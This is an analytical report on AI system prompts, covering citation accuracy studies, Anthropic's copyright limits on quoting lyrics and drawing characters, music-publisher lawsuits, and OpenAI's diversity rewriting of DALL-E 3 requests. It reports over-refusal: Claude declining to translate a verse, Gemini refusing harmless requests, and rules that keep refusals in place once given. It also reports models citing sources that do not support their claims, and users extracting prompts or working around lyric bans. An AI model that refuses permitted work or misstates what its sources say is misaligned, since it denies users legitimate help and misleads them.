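Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, looked more closely at where citations fail. They gave 14 models 130 research questions, some of which required combining many sources. Every model ran in the same kind of research agent, with a system prompt that set a citation format and a minimum amount of searching. A program then paired each claim with its citation and checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic, and whether it supported the claim's facts. Another model judged the last two, and the researchers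 reviewed 50 to 100 of its factual judgements by hand.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links always worked and usually led to a page on the right topic, but fewer than half of its claims passed the factual check. Clicking a link to see whether it opens a relevant page is therefore a poor test of the claim it is cited for.

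The true rate of support may be higher than these figures. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been intended to cover. A claim also failed if the judging model's verdict was uncertain. For the topic check, the judging model received only the first 5,000 characters of a page, and if the same limit applied to the factual check, it would have missed any support further down. The companies have also released newer models. But these problems would have to be very large to raise the rate from 48% to one that users could rely on.

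Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models, from 2 to 150. The share of claims that passed the factual check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the shares of working links and on-topic pages stayed above 92%. The researchers blame information overload, meaning that a model with too many pages to read starts to mix up which fact came from which page. This is plausible, though a longer search may also lead a model to make more ambitious claims that are harder to support. The upper limit of 150 calls is also far above the 2 to 20 in Claude 4's rules, so the size of the drop doesn't carry over to ordinary chats. The result is still good evidence against treating a long search as a sign of a reliable answer.

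None of these studies isolates the effect of citation instructions on accuracy. *DeepTRACE* measured finished products, each with its own model, prompt and search engine, so a bad score could come from any of the three. Onweller and colleagues gave every model the same kind of agent, which makes the models easier to compare, but they didn't vary the citation rules. Amani and colleagues changed the instructions while keeping the model fixed, but in that experiment they counted searches and did not check citations. They also found that each platform's search engine strongly favours certain websites, so the engine can affect which sources an answer cites regardless of the prompt. Testing the tagging rules would mean giving one model the same search results twice, with different citation instructions each time.

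## Copyright limits on quoting, summarising and drawing

With a search tool, Claude can receive the full text of a news article, and it could repeat all of that text to the user. Anthropic uses the prompt to prevent this. In the extracted Claude 4 prompt of May 2025, the copyright rules were part of the search instructions, and Anthropic stated most of them several times in slightly different words. Willison quotes them at length. They come to roughly this:

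1. Include at most one quotation per response. It must have fewer than 15 words, quotation marks and a citation.
2. Never copy a "chunk" of 20 or more words from search results.
3. Never write a "displacive" summary of 30 or more words, meaning one so full that it could replace reading the source. Any summary must be much shorter than the original and substantially different from it.
4. Never reproduce song lyrics, whether exact, approximate or encoded.
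5. If the user asks whether an answer is fair use (the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission), define the term in general and decline to judge the case.
6. Never apologise for copyright infringement or admit to it, even if the user accuses Claude of it.

The ban on lyrics has no minimum length, and Anthropic extended it to haikus. This makes sense because a word limit protects long texts much better than short ones. Fourteen words are a tiny part of a news article but may be an entire haiku or most of a chorus. Anthropic included an example for Claude in which a parent asks for the first verse of "Let It Go" to put on an ice-and-princesses page for a daughter's birthday. Claude declines and offers to write a new poem about an ice princess.

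### The limits applied to one article

Suppose a local newspaper publishes a 400-word article about a swimming pool, and a user asks Claude what the article says. It quotes the mayor: "We cannot keep pouring money into a pool that leaks faster than we fill it." That sentence has exactly 15 words. Claude could answer with a short summary:

> A council committee voted 7 to 6 to close the Eastford pool in March because repairs would cost €2.1 million.

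It could also add three more sentences:

> Opponents collected 3,400 signatures. The nearest other pool is 18 kilometres away, and the local school has no money for buses. The full council votes on 12 February.

| What the answer might contain | Words | Do the Claude 4 rules permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| "leaks faster than we fill it", with a citation | 6 | Yes |
| The mayor's whole sentence | 15 | No under the limit of "fewer than 15", yes under a later ban on "more than 15" |
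| A longer sentence from a councillor | 18 | No, although it is too short to count as a chunk |
| Two phrases of five words each | 10 | No, because Claude can use only one quotation |
| The short summary | 20 | Yes |
| The short summary plus the three extra sentences | 48 | Only if it isn't displacive |

The inconsistency over 15 words hardly matters, and Anthropic repeats the stricter limit straight after the looser one. The chunk rule is more confusing, since it seems to permit up to 19 copied words while the quotation rule allows only 14. The higher limit may be for text outside quotation marks, but then Claude could copy more by leaving them out. Another line in the same block forbids reproducing any copyrighted material, even as a quotation from a search result, which taken literally would rule out the six-word phrase too.

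The summary limit has a bigger effect on users. The 48-word version copies none of the article's wording, is 12% of its length and consists of facts, which copyright doesn't protect. It also includes the date of the full council's vote, probably the most useful thing in the article for a resident who wants to save the pool. But many people who only wanted the news would never open the article after reading it, so Claude could reasonably count the longer version as displacive and give only the short one. A summary that answers the user's question better is generally more likely to break this rule.

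The newspaper still has a fair complaint, because it paid a reporter to sit through the meeting and earns nothing from a reader who never visits its website. But a fixed word limit ignores the source's length. Thirty words are 7.5% of this article but 0.3% of a 10,000-word report, and even a 48-word summary would replace almost none of that report.

### How the limits changed by May 2026

An unverified copy of the Claude Opus 4.8 prompt, dated 28 May 2026, has a longer and sterner set of rules.

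| | Claude 4, May 2025 | Opus 4.8, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations under 15 words | One per response | One per source |
| Displacive summaries | None of 30 words or more | None of 15 words or more |
| Structure of an article | No specific rule in the passages Willison quotes | No copied headings, no point-by-point retelling |
| Apology for infringement | Never | Never, if the infringement was accidental |

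The limit on quotations is looser, since an answer that draws on five sources could now contain five quotations, although Anthropic tells Claude to paraphrase almost everything in research of that size. The limit on summaries is twice as strict. It also fits badly with another instruction in the same copy, to offer a summary of two or three sentences when a user asks for passages from an article, because three sentences totalling 14 words would be of little use. Even the short pool summary, at 20 words, might now be too long.

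In one example, a user asks Claude to read out the paragraphs of a news article about a chief executive's promises to Congress on data privacy. Claude quotes eight words of the testimony and paraphrases the rest. Anthropic explains that the exact wording of a statement under oath has legal significance, and that a paraphrase would lose the commitment. The example is more helpful than the word limits, which don't help a model choose which words to quote. A model can apply Anthropic's reason to other cases, such as a contract or a politician's promise.

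In this copy of the system prompt, Anthropic ranks copyright above helpfulness and everything else except safety. Elsewhere, it tells Claude to decline a request only if helping would create a specific risk of serious harm. Quoting a verse of a pop song creates no such risk, so Claude has to treat copyright as an exception that the general rule doesn't mention.

### Lyrics in the published prompt

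Anthropic added a lyrics rule to its published text on 1 September 2026, in the prompt for Fable 5.1. Because this is the core prompt, the rule applies to every chat in the app, even if search is off. It forbids Claude to repeat even part of a song's lyrics or a poem, or any passage from a book or article. The rule also lists several ways users might try to get around the ban, such as asking for only the last lines, asking for the melody note by note, or pasting in a song one line at a time and claiming to have written it. Willison compares system prompts to warning signs, which often suggest that somebody has already done the thing they warn against, and these examples do read like tricks that had worked.

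Once Claude has declined such a request, it must also decline narrower or reworded versions for the rest of the conversation, and offer to describe or analyse the work instead. This stops users from collecting a song piece by piece, but it also makes a mistaken refusal hard to undo, particularly when the mistake is about a date.

Anthropic permits lyrics and poems first published before 1929, and gives a Shakespeare sonnet, a Keats ode and the libretto of a Puccini aria as examples. Claude must judge the date from its own knowledge, not from what the user tells it, and must decline if it is unsure. It may therefore decline even when the user has the original sheet music with the year printed on it.

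The "before 1929" cutoff is also out of date, though it was correct in 2024. US copyright in works of that period lasts until the end of the 95th year after publication, so works from 1930 became free to use on 1 January 2026, and the cutoff for 2026 should be "before 1931". Under the prompt's wording, Claude should refuse to reproduce the lyrics of "Singin' in the Rain" (1929) and "I Got Rhythm" (1930), although anyone in the United States can now print them. Anthropic may have wanted a margin for error, but it seems more likely that nobody updated the date. Anthropic already gives the model the current date, so the prompt could permit anything published at least 96 years before the current year, which would never need updating.

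Anthropic's test can pass works that are still in copyright outside the United States. Britain and the European Union generally protect a work for 70 years after its author's death. T. S. Eliot published *The Waste Land* in 1922 and died in 1965, so the poem passes the test but remains in copyright in Britain until the end of 2035.

The exception also has a gap, because it names only lyrics and poems while the ban covers passages from books too. Read literally, the instructions let Claude recite a Keats ode but not a paragraph of *Pride and Prejudice*, which is a few years older. Anthropic is very unlikely to have intended this, and the model may well quote the novel anyway.

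### Pictures drawn with code

Anthropic doesn't offer a dedicated image generator, but Claude can draw by writing code, often in SVG, a text format for describing shapes and colours that browsers display as images. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic applies the copyright rule to SVG, web-page mock-ups, plotting scripts and pictures made of keyboard characters. Claude must not reproduce a specific artwork, book cover, poster, logo or product design. It must not draw a known character at all, because Anthropic considers a character protected in any pose, colour or style.

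Claude has to judge a drawing request by what the finished picture would show, even if the user never names the character. If it declines, it can name the character once, but it can't list the features it is leaving out or say what would bring a drawing closer to the original, even when a user asks it to critique its own drawing. Claude can still draw generic subjects, public-domain works, characters it invents, and versions of the user's own artwork or logo.

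In Anthropic's main example, which again involves a child's birthday, a parent asks for a banner with a blue hedgehog running very fast and adds that their son "loves that little guy". Claude answers that this is Sonic, the video game character, and that it can't draw him. It offers an original character instead, a grinning axolotl skateboarding across the words "HAPPY BIRTHDAY" with confetti behind it.

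Willison sent Fable 5.1 the parent's request and got nearly the same reply, including the skateboard, the grin and the confetti. This shows that the text in the prompt reached the model and strongly affected its reply. It doesn't show that Claude can recognize other characters from a description, since its instructions already contained the correct answer to this exact request. Other parents who type a similar request may all receive the same axolotl, even though it is supposed to be original.

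A user on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, asked the free version of Claude to draw Sonic. It also declined, but then offered an original speedy blue hedgehog with the same energetic spirit. Under the Fable 5.1 rule, Claude should avoid this sort of disguised copy. Another user suspected that the free version was running a different model with different instructions, which is possible. If so, the reply suggests that Claude can refuse to draw the character without this rule, and that the rule mainly affects what it draws instead.

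In the second example, a user asks for the cover of *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, as close to the original as possible. Claude replies that a repainted or rearranged version "would still be his caterpillar", meaning the author Eric Carle's. It then offers a new cover in a similar spirit or a discussion of the composition. Claude puts these options in a numbered list, although elsewhere in the prompt Anthropic bans bullet points when Claude declines a task.

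### The music publishers' lawsuits

Anthropic's dispute with the music industry is older than any of these prompts. Concord Music Group, ABKCO Music and companies in the Universal Music Group sued Anthropic on 18 October 2023, listing 500 songs in their complaint. They objected to Anthropic training Claude on their lyrics and to Claude repeating those lyrics to users. They also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would bind Anthropic while the case continued.

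The two sides settled part of that request in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which the judge signed on 2 January 2025. Without admitting wrongdoing, Anthropic agreed to keep its existing "guardrails" against infringing output and to apply consistent ones to new models and products. It can change them as long as it doesn't materially weaken them. If the publishers report that the guardrails are failing to block lyrics, Anthropic must investigate and reply in writing with either a plan or a clear statement that it won't act.

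The agreement doesn't specify what the guardrails are. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Agrees to Enforce Copyright Guardrails on New AI Tools* describes them as filters on Claude's responses. Prompt text could also be a guardrail, but it is unlikely to be the only one, because the agreement covers Anthropic's models and products in general, and developers who use the API don't get the app's prompt.

In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee refused to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics during the case. Lee did not accept the publishers' argument about irreparable harm to their licensing market and did not address fair use (Brittain, 2025). In October 2025, Lee let the publishers pursue claims that Anthropic is responsible when Claude's users generate lyrics (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*). That gives Anthropic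 a good reason to restrict what Claude writes, whatever a court decides about training.

In March 2026, both sides asked for summary judgment, a decision without a full trial. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers argue that Claude competes with licensed sources of lyrics and call the guardrails "after-the-fact". They also quote testimony in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that models shouldn't output copyrighted content because doing so is illegal. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic argues that its use of the lyrics was "transformative" because it helped Claude understand human language. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI copyright cases, listed a hearing for 21 October 2026.

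Two newer lawsuits focus on how Anthropic obtained its training data. The first group of publishers filed one in January 2026 over alleged downloads of pirated lyrics through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026). Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell filed the other on 28 August 2026, according to Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026). The two companies accuse Anthropic of pirating the lyrics and sheet music of hundreds of artists, including the Beatles and Taylor Swift, according to Claims Journal's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over Songs Used in AI Training* (2026). ChannelNews' *Sony And Warner Sue Anthropic Over Alleged Music Piracy* reports that they also allege Claude can repeat some lyrics word for word.

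A rule about Claude's answers could help with that last allegation but not with the claims about downloading. It might not even prevent liability for reproduction. The Next Web's *Sony Music and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic over song lyrics* notes that a Munich court has held that memorising lyrics inside a model is itself reproduction. If other courts agree, a model could infringe copyright without ever showing anyone a lyric.

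### Whether the newest lawsuit led to the lyrics rule

Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 is dated four days after Sony and Warner filed their suit. Willison doubts this is a coincidence. The suspicion is reasonable, but it is based on the dates, and Willison cites no explanation from Anthropic.

Other facts make the connection less clear. Claude's search instructions already banned lyrics by May 2025, and Anthropic had promised the first group of publishers that it would apply guardrails to every new model. Fable 5.1 was a new model, so it would have needed a prompt that week anyway. The new text also covers logos, book covers and app icons, which have nothing to do with music. Willison suggests that the drawing rules were instead added because Fable may now be good enough at SVG for copying to have become a problem.

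Anthropic's later prompts for another model, Opus 5, don't fit the theory well either. The published prompts of 30 October and 9 November 2026 contain no rule on lyrics or drawn characters, and a company reacting urgently to a lawsuit would presumably have changed all its main models. Opus 5 may get such rules some other way, though. Its prompt mentions an `ip_reminder` ("IP" probably means intellectual property), one of several messages that Anthropic may send Claude when an automatic detector fires or some other condition is met. The suit could still have affected the timing or wording of the Fable rule, but the dates alone don't show whether it did.

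### What the limits protect and what they cost

Copying a verse into a birthday card does the songwriter almost no harm, but a product that supplies the verse to anyone who asks can take visitors away from websites that pay for the right to show lyrics. Anthropic also faces claims over what its users generate, while a parent who puts Sonic on a banner is very unlikely to hear from the character's owner. A company can therefore reasonably refuse some copying that its users could safely do themselves.

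Fixed limits also mean that the model doesn't have to judge fair use, which it is badly placed to do. Fair use depends on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much someone copies, and the effect on the market. Claude rarely knows what a user will do with a quotation, so it can't assess the purpose or the market effect with much confidence. One commenter on Hacker News suspects that the Fable 5.1 text is written partly "for the other side's lawyers", since a flat ban is easier to defend in court than a model's grasp of a general principle. That is speculation, but it would explain why Anthropic lists so many specific evasions.

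The limits also block some quotations that are probably fair use under the same four factors. None of the factors is a word count, so 15 words isn't a legal boundary. A student who wants to compare two 20-word sentences from a novel has a strong claim to fair use, as does a critic who discusses one line of a song. Under the Fable 5.1 rule, the assistant can't quote any of these lines for them. The unpublished search instructions may still permit a short quotation, but the published text has no such allowance.

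The drawing rules make an explicit exception for a person's own artwork, but the lyrics rule has no matching exception for a person's own words. Anthropic treats "this is my own song" as a possible trick, and Claude can't check who wrote a verse, so it can't distinguish a songwriter who pastes in an unfinished chorus one line at a time from someone trying to extract the lyrics of a hit song.

The copy of the Opus 4.8 prompt handles this better. In one example, a user asks for a song in the style of the singer Addison Rae and supplies a line for the chorus. Claude searches the web for the line, finds that it belongs to one of Rae's existing songs, and offers to help write something original instead. If the user supplied an unpublished verse, the search would presumably find nothing and Claude could write the song. A search doesn't prove authorship, since many old lyrics aren't online, but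 it is much fairer than treating the user with suspicion.

There is little evidence on how often Claude gets these cases wrong. One user in the Hacker News discussion reports that Claude refused to translate a single verse of the Italian song "Tu vuò fà l'americano", and says that such refusals began long before the new prompt. Others describe similar trouble with Google's Gemini. When one user pasted in lyrics and asked for an explanation, Gemini reportedly avoided the actual words. It reportedly told another that the lyrics of a song it had just written were copyrighted. These anecdotes come from people annoyed enough to post. They show that excessive refusals happen, but not how often or whether a prompt caused them.

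There is equally little evidence about Claude reproducing text it shouldn't. The allegation that it repeats lyrics word for word comes from a party to a lawsuit, and if the publishers tested Claude through the API, the app's rules wouldn't have applied. A proper test would give the same model requests involving recent hits, songs from before 1931, users' own verses and short quotations for criticism, with and without the copyright instructions. Counting both wrong refusals and wrong reproductions would show whether the instructions help or just make Claude refuse more.

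A user who meets one of these refusals may take it for the model's own opinion. In the Claude 4 prompt, Anthropic told Claude not to mention copyright needlessly. It also told Claude not to explain why it won't help with something, because explanations come across as "preachy and annoying". Claude was not supposed to apologise even if a user pointed out that it had copied a paragraph by mistake. The user would probably think the assistant was stubborn or evasive, when it was following a company's precaution against admitting liability.

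Anthropic's reason for that precaution was that Claude is not a lawyer, a statement Willison found three times in the Claude 4 rules. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, however, Anthropic has Claude make a fairly confident legal judgement by telling a user that a rearranged version of Eric Carle's caterpillar would still belong to him.

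## How ChatGPT rewrote image requests to diversify the people shown

OpenAI added the image generator DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT in October 2023. ChatGPT replaced each user's request with a longer text of its own, a step called prompt rewriting, and the image generator received only that text. For a few months in late 2023, OpenAI's instructions for this step included a detailed rule about the gender and ethnic origin of the people in a picture. ChatGPT has newer image generators now, but few hidden tool instructions are as well documented as this rule, from the problem OpenAI wanted to fix to the rule's removal.

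### From the request to the picture

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a report on the product's risks and safeguards, describes roughly four stages:

1. The user typed a request. Automatic classifiers and lists of blocked terms checked it, and ChatGPT could also refuse.
2. GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT, rewrote the request under rules in its system prompt. It added detail to vague requests and took out things that OpenAI didn't want drawn, such as the names of public figures.
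3. DALL-E 3 drew a picture from the rewritten text.
4. More classifiers examined the picture and could block it before the user saw it.

In *Now add a walrus*, Willison (2023) asked ChatGPT for "a super posh pelican with a monocle watching the Monaco F1". ChatGPT turned this into four captions, for a photo, an illustration, a watercolour and a vector image. The photo caption described a "refined pelican wearing a shiny gold monocle" perched on a railing, with yachts in the harbour behind it. Willison hadn't asked for a railing, a harbour or yachts, or for a range of styles. The styles varied because OpenAI had told ChatGPT to write four captions by default, make them as diverse as possible, and begin each with the type of image.

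Users could read the rewritten captions by clicking on a picture, although on a phone they had to turn the screen sideways first. OpenAI told ChatGPT not to list or refer to the captions before or after the images, and repeated the ban in capitals in a note that came back with each batch of pictures. The ban was hard to reconcile with the start of the same instructions, which asked ChatGPT to summarise the captions in plain text.

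Outsiders got the rules behind the rewrite by asking ChatGPT to repeat its instructions. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* notes that OpenAI had not confirmed the extracted text, but that different accounts produced the same text. Willison also extracted it. The system card supports at least the outline of the rules, because OpenAI says there that it had tuned ChatGPT's rewriting to describe a wider range of people.

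### The diversity rule

When OpenAI tested an early version of DALL-E 3 with a small group of users, the people in the generated images were mostly white, young and female. According to OpenAI, the model defaults to the same skew and tends towards a Western point of view when a request leaves these details open. What the testers asked for could also explain some of the skew in their images.

OpenAI had ChatGPT add specific attributes to vague image requests instead of trying to change the image model itself. OpenAI calls this "grounding", and it leaves fewer details to the image model's defaults. For example, a request for "a portrait of a veterinarian" might become a request for a veterinarian of a particular gender and origin.

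The rule changed during the autumn. The Decoder and Willison published the October wording. *Dalle System prompt 27-11* (Kotrotsos, 2023), a copy from late November, includes a new line on probability.

| | October 2023 | Late November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What to state | Descent and gender of each person | The same |
| How to choose | "Grounded in reality", with no occupation all one gender or race | The same, but with all possible descents equally likely |
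| The words "various" and "diverse" | Only for groups of more than three people | Never |
| What to leave alone | Memes, the origins of fictional characters, people who aren't visible | The same |
| Usual number of pictures | Four | One |

Conitzer and Leben, writing for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, give the same equal-probability wording from a copy that Leben extracted in December. The wording is fairly certain because two separate extractions, about three weeks apart, match.

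The ban on "diverse" is sensible if the aim is control, because a caption that describes each nurse specifies who appears, while "a diverse group of nurses" leaves that to the image generator. The two instructions on how to choose are harder to reconcile. ChatGPT had to give every descent an equal share and also keep the picture realistic, but most workplaces don't have equal shares of every descent.

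OpenAI's list of exceptions also left out historical scenes, although it protected the origins of fictional characters. To work out that Vikings need different treatment, ChatGPT would have had to rely on the more general instructions to stay grounded in reality and maintain the user's intent.

#### What equal chances would mean

OpenAI gave six examples of descent: Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT chose only from these six and was equally likely to pick each.

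Each label would come up one time in six, or 16.7%. But "Caucasian" and "White" mean the same thing in everyday American usage, so white people would appear 33.3% of the time, twice as often as any other group on the list, even though the rule requires equality. East Asian people would never appear. If a user asked for five men signing the US Constitution, the chance that all five would be white is one third to the fifth power, or 1 in 243.

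The real proportions must have been different. OpenAI introduced the six as "some examples", so ChatGPT was free to add others, and a language model told to give options equal probability doesn't choose them equally often. It also can't balance its choices over time, because it has no access to what it wrote in other people's chats. ChatGPT could still vary the people across captions when it wrote four at once, but not when it wrote one caption per request and the picture showed only one person.

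### How well the instructions worked

OpenAI tested its tuned instructions against the untuned ones. It also tried having another language model revise ChatGPT's caption before DALL-E 3 received it.

| ChatGPT's instructions | Second rewrite | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | None | 60.8 |
| Untuned | By a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 |
| Untuned | By GPT-4 | 71.6 |
| Tuned (the version OpenAI released) | None | 64.0 |
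| Tuned | By GPT-4 | 75.3 |
| Tuned | By a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 77.1 |

The score combines accuracy on several sub-tasks that represent what OpenAI considered ideal behaviour. OpenAI's evaluations checked whether ChatGPT added gender and race to the requests that needed them, and in what proportions. OpenAI warns that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so a score of 64.0 doesn't mean that 64% of the pictures were fair.

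Tuning the instructions raised the score by 3.2 points, while having a second model rewrite the request again added 10 to 13 points with either set of instructions. OpenAI released the version with only the tuned instructions because it was simpler and faster, though it achieved only about a fifth of the best configuration's improvement. The second rewrite probably helped more because the second model had only that task, while ChatGPT also had to hold a conversation and follow many other rules about pictures.

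These scores probably don't reflect the equal-probability rule, because the system card is dated 3 October 2023 and the October copies of the prompt don't contain the rule. OpenAI may have added it later because the softer wording had achieved little, but the company hasn't explained the change.

### Potato kings

A rewrite can also add people where nobody wanted them, which OpenAI calls over-grounding. Its system card gives an example about tiny potato kings. One caption stayed on the subject, with potato kings on thrones overlooking potato farms. Another caption from ChatGPT changed the picture by putting the kings in a palace of golden potatoes and adding two humans to the crowd of potato citizens: a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin and curly dark hair, and a young white woman with freckles.

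OpenAI says this was a problem especially in early versions. The line "Adjust only human descriptions", which is in every copy of the rule from 2023, looks like a fix for it. It seems to have worked for Willison. ChatGPT didn't give an ethnicity to his pelican or to the walrus that was added later, even when he had both turned into Muppets.

Even a correct addition to a description of a person can change other parts of the image. When OpenAI added the word "Japanese" to a caption about an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, the man's appearance changed as intended, but so did the blurred scenery behind him. The new background would have been wrong for a user who wanted a picture of a local park.

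The image generator can also copy an attribute from one person to another whose description leaves it out. In a test with two musicians, OpenAI described the guitarist as Asian and didn't specify the violinist's origin, and the violinist came out looking similar. This didn't happen when it described the guitarist as African. The first result gives some support to the part of the rule that required a description of each person.

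OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that automatic rewriting can change the meaning of a request, carry biases of its own and go against what a particular user wants.

### OpenAI removes the rule

In January 2024, about a month after Leben extracted the rule, Conitzer found that OpenAI had removed it. Conitzer and Leben report that the removal had obvious effects on the pictures, and they show two from that month, one of basketball players and one of scientists. Two pictures aren't enough to establish how much changed, especially since the same request gives different results each time.

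OpenAI dropped the diversity rule but kept the rest of the image instructions. A copy from 15 February 2024 and the July copy in *Exploring the Dalle Tool Guidelines Provided by ChatGPT* (2024) both have rules on artists' styles, real people and copyrighted characters, but neither has a diversity rule. Conitzer and Leben don't know why OpenAI dropped the rule. Google's trouble with similar pictures can't have been the reason, because it came in February, after the rule was gone.

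Conitzer and Leben use the removed rule to ask what proportions an image generator should aim for. They imagine 100 pictures of doctors and compare four possible targets.

| Target | Black doctors per 100 pictures |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for each of five racial groups in the US census | 20 |
| The same share as in the US population | 14 |
| The same share as among US doctors | 6 |
| No correction | Unclear, perhaps fewer than 6 |

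The last row could fall below 6 because Black doctors may be rarer in the training images than in real hospitals. OpenAI's rule was closest to the first row, although its six examples would give about 17 if ChatGPT took them literally. Conitzer and Leben object that equal chances could give a fifth of the pictures a trait that only 1% of real people have. They prefer one of the middle two rows, which they describe as the world as it ought to be and the world as it is. They accept, however, that someone could defend equal chances as compensation for past unfairness.

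Their objection is convincing for a product that claims to show the world accurately, but weaker for a single picture in a birthday card, where any doctor would do. Both middle rows also depend on choosing a population to match. The figures of 14 and 6 are for the United States, and a user in Nairobi or Seoul would need quite different ones. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that its defaults may not match the population of any specific place.

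A single user can't check whether these targets are met, because proportions only appear over many pictures. A user who asks for a doctor and gets one who doesn't match what they had in mind may conclude that the image generator got the request wrong, when ChatGPT had added a detail they never gave.

### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, Google let its Gemini app create pictures of people. According to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024), many people were outraged by pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and by the app's apparent refusal to draw white people. Google switched the feature off about three weeks after launch. US federal policy later cited similar images.

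In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, named two causes of the problem. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a user who asked for football players wouldn't always get one ethnicity, but it hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and it refused harmless requests that it treated as sensitive.

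If Google's own account can be trusted, this much is known about the cause, but the idea that Gemini had a hidden rewriting rule like ChatGPT's is conjecture. Raghavan mentions neither a system prompt nor any rewriting of requests. "Tuning" could equally mean further training or editing instructions, and OpenAI used the same word for its changes to ChatGPT's system prompt.

One would expect the Viking pictures from a rule that adds descents to every person, with no exception for history. Raghavan stresses that the Gemini app is separate from Google's underlying models, which fits a fault in the instructions or the surrounding software. But training on varied pictures could also have produced the Viking pictures. The refusals are harder to explain with a fixed rule, because a written instruction doesn't become stricter by itself. Google may have had two unrelated problems, one in the instructions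 and one in the model, or neither may have involved a hidden prompt.

### Diversity and historical accuracy

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the problem the Gemini pictures had made famous. They built DoFaiR, a set of 756 groups of people from real historical events, 600 for testing race and 156 for gender. For each one, a language model used Wikipedia to work out which racial or gender groups had taken part. Two people checked a sample of 130 and found about 93% of the labels correct.

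The researchers then asked DALL-E 3 for pictures of each group, with and without an added phrase calling for diversity. A face classifier sorted the people in the pictures into seven racial categories. The researchers measured how often a picture correctly showed whether each category had taken part, and how many more categories it showed than had taken part. The table gives this second measure as a number of categories, converted from a percentage of the seven.

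| Request to DALL-E 3 | Correct on who took part | Extra racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No added phrase | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "From diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| A phrase saying that skin colour and race don't matter for the role | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| The first phrase, plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| The second phrase, plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Both phrases made the pictures more varied and less accurate. Accuracy fell by about eight percentage points, which is considerable, though the pictures weren't very accurate to begin with. The classifier must have misjudged some faces, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the percentages. The results for race are also more reliable than those for gender, where one row for DALL-E 3 repeats another model's numbers exactly, probably by mistake.

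Wan and colleagues did not test OpenAI's rule. They took both phrases from earlier research, adapting one, and the phrases asked for diversity outright, whereas OpenAI told ChatGPT to stay grounded in reality and keep to the user's intent. The study therefore shows how DALL-E 3 responds to a request for diversity in a historical scene. ChatGPT would have sent it such a request if it had applied the rule without accounting for the historical setting, but the study doesn't measure how often that happened.

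In the tests in the last two rows, a language model received Wikipedia passages about the event and used them to add facts about who was there. The resulting pictures were more accurate than those made with no diversity phrase. Only asking the model to think step by step worked less well. Accuracy returned to about the original level with the first phrase, but not quite to that level with the second. Rewriting a request can evidently make historical pictures more accurate if the model doing the rewriting has the relevant facts and is told to use them.

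The study excluded Gemini because Google had switched off its ability to generate pictures of people, so the results can't be used to compare OpenAI with Google.

### "Traditional" clothes

OpenAI's API also rewrote requests for DALL-E 3 and returned the new text with the picture. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) used the rewritten requests to examine a different kind of stereotype. The study covered people from 206 countries doing five everyday activities: cooking at home, drinking coffee in a coffee shop, jogging, playing soccer and working on a laptop. DALL-E 3 and Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview each produced one picture for every combination of country and activity, 2,060 in all.

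Alsudais labelled 28.4% of the pictures as showing traditional clothing. The figure was 70.4% for countries in the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% for South Asia. Some pictures showed people jogging or playing soccer in clothes unsuited to sport.

The rewritten texts may explain the traditional clothing in DALL-E 3's pictures. When Alsudais asked for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking at home, OpenAI's rewrite specified traditional Saudi clothes, a traditional dish and a kitchen with geometric patterns. The word "traditional" appeared in the rewritten text for 50.3% of DALL-E 3's pictures with traditional clothing, compared with 16.6% of those without it.

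This is a correlation, and a good part of it may come from the choice of activities.

| Activity | Rewritten texts with "traditional" | Pictures with traditional clothing, both models |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 88.5% | 44.7% |
| Drinking coffee | 31.5% | 42.5% |
| Jogging | 10.1% | 19.4% |
| Playing soccer | 4.3% | 23.3% |
| Working on a laptop | 1.0% | 12.1% |

Cooking had the highest figure in both columns, but the word could easily refer to the food. Even if the word had no connection with clothing within any one activity, cooking would still supply many of the pictures with traditional clothes and most of the texts with the word. Based on the table's figures, the word would then appear in the texts for about 39% of pictures with traditional clothing and 22% of the rest, which is half the gap Alsudais found. This calculation is rough because the clothing figures combine both models and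 only DALL-E 3's rewritten texts are available.

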